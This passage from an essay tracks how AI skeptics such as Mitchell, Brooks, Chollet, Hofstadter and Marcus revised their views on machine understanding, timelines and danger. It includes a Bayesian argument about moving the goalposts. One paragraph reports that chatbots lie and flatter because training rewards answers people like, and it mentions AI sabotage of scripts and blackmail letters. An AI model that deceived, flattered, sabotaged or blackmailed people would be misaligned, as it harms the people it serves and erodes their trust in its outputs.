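This is weak evidence that they persuaded anyone. The voting system failed at the end, and people had to vote by email, which some of them may not have bothered to do. If 500 people had voted each time, and we treat the two votes as separate samples, the standard error of the change would be

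$$\sqrt{\frac{0.67\times0.33}{500}+\frac{0.64\times0.36}{500}}\approx 0.03,$$

which is as large as the swing itself. The organisers also draw a conclusion that doesn't follow. Munk Debates (2023) says that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, but three points is the net change. If 10% had moved one way and 7% the other, the result would have been the same.

### Clever Hans at a conference

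Mitchell's later work is mostly about how to find out what happens inside the models. In a two-part newsletter essay in early 2025, she considered whether they contain world models, compact internal representations of how things work. Her main example was a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers found they could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity, which looked like a world model. Others examined the network more closely and found many small rules, each of which applied to a few squares and situations. Mitchell was inclined to think that language models also rely on large collections of such rules.

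This extends the idea of a shortcut. A model that relies on a single telltale word fails when that word is removed, but one that relies on thousands of overlapping local rules may handle most of what users ask and fail only on unusual inputs. The difference between such a model and one that understands then depends partly on how unusual the test inputs are.

In July 2025 she wrote in *Science* that chatbots lie because of the roles they learn to play from human writing and because training rewards answers people like. She saw no need to assume a hidden motive. That explains much of the behaviour well, but a sabotaged script or a blackmail letter can still do harm without a hidden motive behind it.

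At the NeurIPS conference that December, Mitchell told machine learning researchers to test their systems as psychologists test babies and animals. Her examples included Clever Hans and a well-known experiment in which babies seemed to prefer a puppet that helped others. Later researchers noticed that the character being helped had bounced at the end of the helpful scene. When they moved the bounce to the other scene, the babies preferred the other puppet. Mitchell doesn't give a date for general AI or a probability of catastrophe in any of this work. She still stresses the dangers she named in 2018, that people will trust these systems too much and that other people will misuse them.

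### Davis, Etzioni and Brooks

Davis kept testing language models, but his reports on GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1 deal with what the models can do and don't return to his one-in-a-hundred estimate from 2019. He had said he would reconsider if machines made startling progress in understanding or tended to pursue purposes of their own, and both questions look much more open now.

Etzioni had proposed a public version of this kind of test in a February 2020 essay for *MIT Technology Review*. He listed milestones, which he called "canaries in the coal mine," that would warn us human-level AI was getting close. They included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and programs that formulate their own learning problems. None had been reached by then, so he saw no reason for alarm. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, but not everywhere a person can drive, so it is hard to say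 whether the first milestone has been reached.

By the end of 2023 Etzioni was alarmed about a different risk, AI-generated misinformation. He told the Associated Press that he expected a flood of it in the coming elections and was "completely terrified". In 2024 he launched TrueMedia, a non-profit group that helped journalists detect faked images and recordings. Convincing fakes had become cheap enough for anyone to make. A machine doesn't need to understand anything to produce them, so this fear is compatible with his earlier doubts.

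Brooks has the clearest record. On 1 January 2018 he published dated forecasts about robots, self-driving cars and space travel, and he has scored them every New Year's Day since. He predicted that a robot as intelligent and attentive as a dog would come no earlier than 2048, and that one that understands people as a six-year-old does would come "not in my lifetime".

He also predicted in the list that the next big thing in AI, beyond deep learning as it then stood, would arrive between 2023 and 2027. In January 2024 he marked this as having happened. He had thought it might be a mixture of neural and symbolic methods, but it was language models. Although this forecast succeeded, he didn't move his other dates earlier. In a 2023 interview with *IEEE Spectrum*, he said that language models are good at producing what an answer should sound like, which is different from what it should be. He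 saw GPT-4 as another case of people mistaking performance for competence. He has a good record against forecasters who promised robots within a few years, but most of his list is about robots, which are hard for reasons that don't apply to software.

### Chollet halves his estimate

Chollet changed his mind about the timing of general AI. In mid-2024 he still described language models as a detour and thought OpenAI had delayed general AI by five to ten years by drawing everyone's attention to them. After o3 did well on his puzzles, he called it a surprising and important advance because it could adapt to tasks it had not seen, which no earlier GPT model had been able to do to that degree. He denied that it was general AI, since it still failed some very easy puzzles.

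In the summer of 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now expected general AI in about five years instead of ten. Earlier that year he had started a company, Ndea, to build it by combining deep learning with programs that write programs. He proposed the same approach in 2017, but now expects it to take much less time.

He did not become correspondingly more worried. In May 2023, around the time of the extinction statement, he had written on Twitter that no existing AI technique could threaten humanity with extinction, no matter how far the scaling trends continued. His reasons for dismissing an intelligence explosion had never depended on the weakness of current networks, so he could revise his view of the timing without changing his view of the danger.

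### Hofstadter's alarm

Douglas Hofstadter linked the question of risk to the question of whether the models understood anything. Melanie Mitchell, his former doctoral student, had drawn on his ideas in her argument against Stuart Russell. In June 2022 Hofstadter was still unimpressed by the models. He wrote in *The Economist* that he and a friend had asked GPT-3 when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and it answered October 2016. He concluded that the model was clueless and did not know it was clueless.

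A year later, in an interview with the game designer Amy Jo Kim, he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that he thought about it every day. He expected machines to far surpass humanity, perhaps soon, and said we would look to them as cockroaches look to us.

He gave two main reasons. One was speed. He had assumed that machines of this kind were centuries away, and then had watched them reach one supposedly unreachable goal after another. The other concerned his theory of the mind. Hofstadter had long argued that thought depends on loops, in which a system turns back and represents itself. A language model produces each word in a single pass through its layers, with no loop inside the pass. He had not believed that such a thing could produce anything resembling deep thought, and now it seemed to him that it could. (The model does read its own earlier words when it produces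 the next one, which is arguably a loop of a sort.)

Hofstadter's fear predated ChatGPT. Mitchell's 2019 book opens with a meeting at Google in 2014, where he told a roomful of engineers that he was terrified. He feared that a few shallow tricks might be enough to imitate intelligence and creativity. Most skeptics found such tricks reassuring, because they thought a machine that used them could not be close to real thought.

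His alarm is not strong evidence about the risk, since it rests on conversations with the models and on the failure of his own theory. He was also not completely won over. In July 2023 he complained in *The Atlantic* that an essay GPT-4 had written in his voice was hollow and nothing like him. But he is the only one of these people who changed his answer to all three questions at once.

| | Do the systems understand? | When will general AI come? | Main danger | What changed, and on what evidence |
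|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | No | Not close, but eventually | Unreliable AI with wide access; misuse | Urgency, after companies released language models widely |
| Mitchell | Perhaps in a way of their own | Gives no date | Misplaced trust; misuse | More open about understanding, after the models became fluent |
| Davis | Tests still expose gaps | Surprised if within 50 years (2019) | Human misuse; bad design (2019) | No new estimate |
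| Etzioni | GPT-3 did not | No sign of it in 2020 | Faked images and disinformation | Fear of misuse, after fakes became cheap |
| Brooks | No | Robot with a child's grasp of people: not in his lifetime | People overestimating AI | Accepted language models as the "next big thing" |
| Chollet | o3 adapts to new tasks; earlier GPT models barely did | About 2030 | Manipulation of people (2018) | Halved his timeline, after o3 and similar models |
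| Hofstadter | Came to think they might | Possibly soon | Machines eclipsing humanity | All three, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 |

### Moving the goalposts

Critics say some skeptics changed so little because, whenever a machine passes a test, they decide that the test didn't matter. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, makes a similar charge against the psychologist Steven Pinker, who he says has thought further progress implausible at every stage since GPT-2. In December 2024 the journalist Casey Newton criticised AI skepticism, and Marcus in particular, for offering people false comfort. Marcus, in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, conceded that some of this was "dead-on" but called the essay one of Newton's most poorly considered. The complaint about comfort fits Marcus badly, since he had spent much of 2023 asking for regulation.

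The skeptics reply that a machine's success on a test can show that the test is flawed. Marcus had already written in *Nautilus* that chatbots could cheat the Turing test, passing for human in conversation by acting paranoid or uncooperative. When Chen and colleagues argued in 2026 that passing the test was evidence of general AI, Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that a benchmark measures particular abilities under controlled conditions. General AI was originally about generality, which no benchmark score establishes.

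Whether this answer is legitimate depends on what else the skeptic knows. Let $U$ be the claim that a machine understands, and write Bayes' rule as odds:

$$\frac{P(U\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{not }U\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid U)}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{not }U)}\times\frac{P(U)}{P(\text{not }U)}.$$

A hypothetical skeptic is 10% confident that a machine understands, and thinks a machine that understands would pass the test 95% of the time. If the skeptic said beforehand that a machine without understanding would pass only 5% of the time, a pass should raise their confidence to about 68%. If they decide afterwards that such a machine would pass 80% of the time, their confidence rises only to about 12%. Nearly all of the disagreement is about that one revised number. Revising it is fair if somebody has found the cue, as Pfungst did with the horse and Niven and Kao did with "not",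 but not if the only reason is that the machine passed.

By this standard the skeptics' record is mixed. Kocijan, Davis and their colleagues could point to real flaws in the Winograd schemas, but those flaws explained only part of the high scores. Marcus says that people misread "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", which was about the limits of pure scaling. The text supports him, and it recommended hybrids. But in 2022 a hybrid meant something close to a new design for AI, and by 2026 he was counting a language model that runs its code through an interpreter as one. Some of his criteria have not changed. In May 2026 he still wanted a system that could watch a new two-hour film and sensibly discuss the plot, the first task he and Davis had offered Elon Musk in 2022.

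Alexander thinks the skeptics are missing a much simpler point. He writes that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that at some point the models will surpass humans. Marcus would dispute that the GPT series will do so. But he wrote that same year that superintelligence will presumably arrive eventually, so he and Alexander disagree mainly about how and when it will arrive and what it would do.
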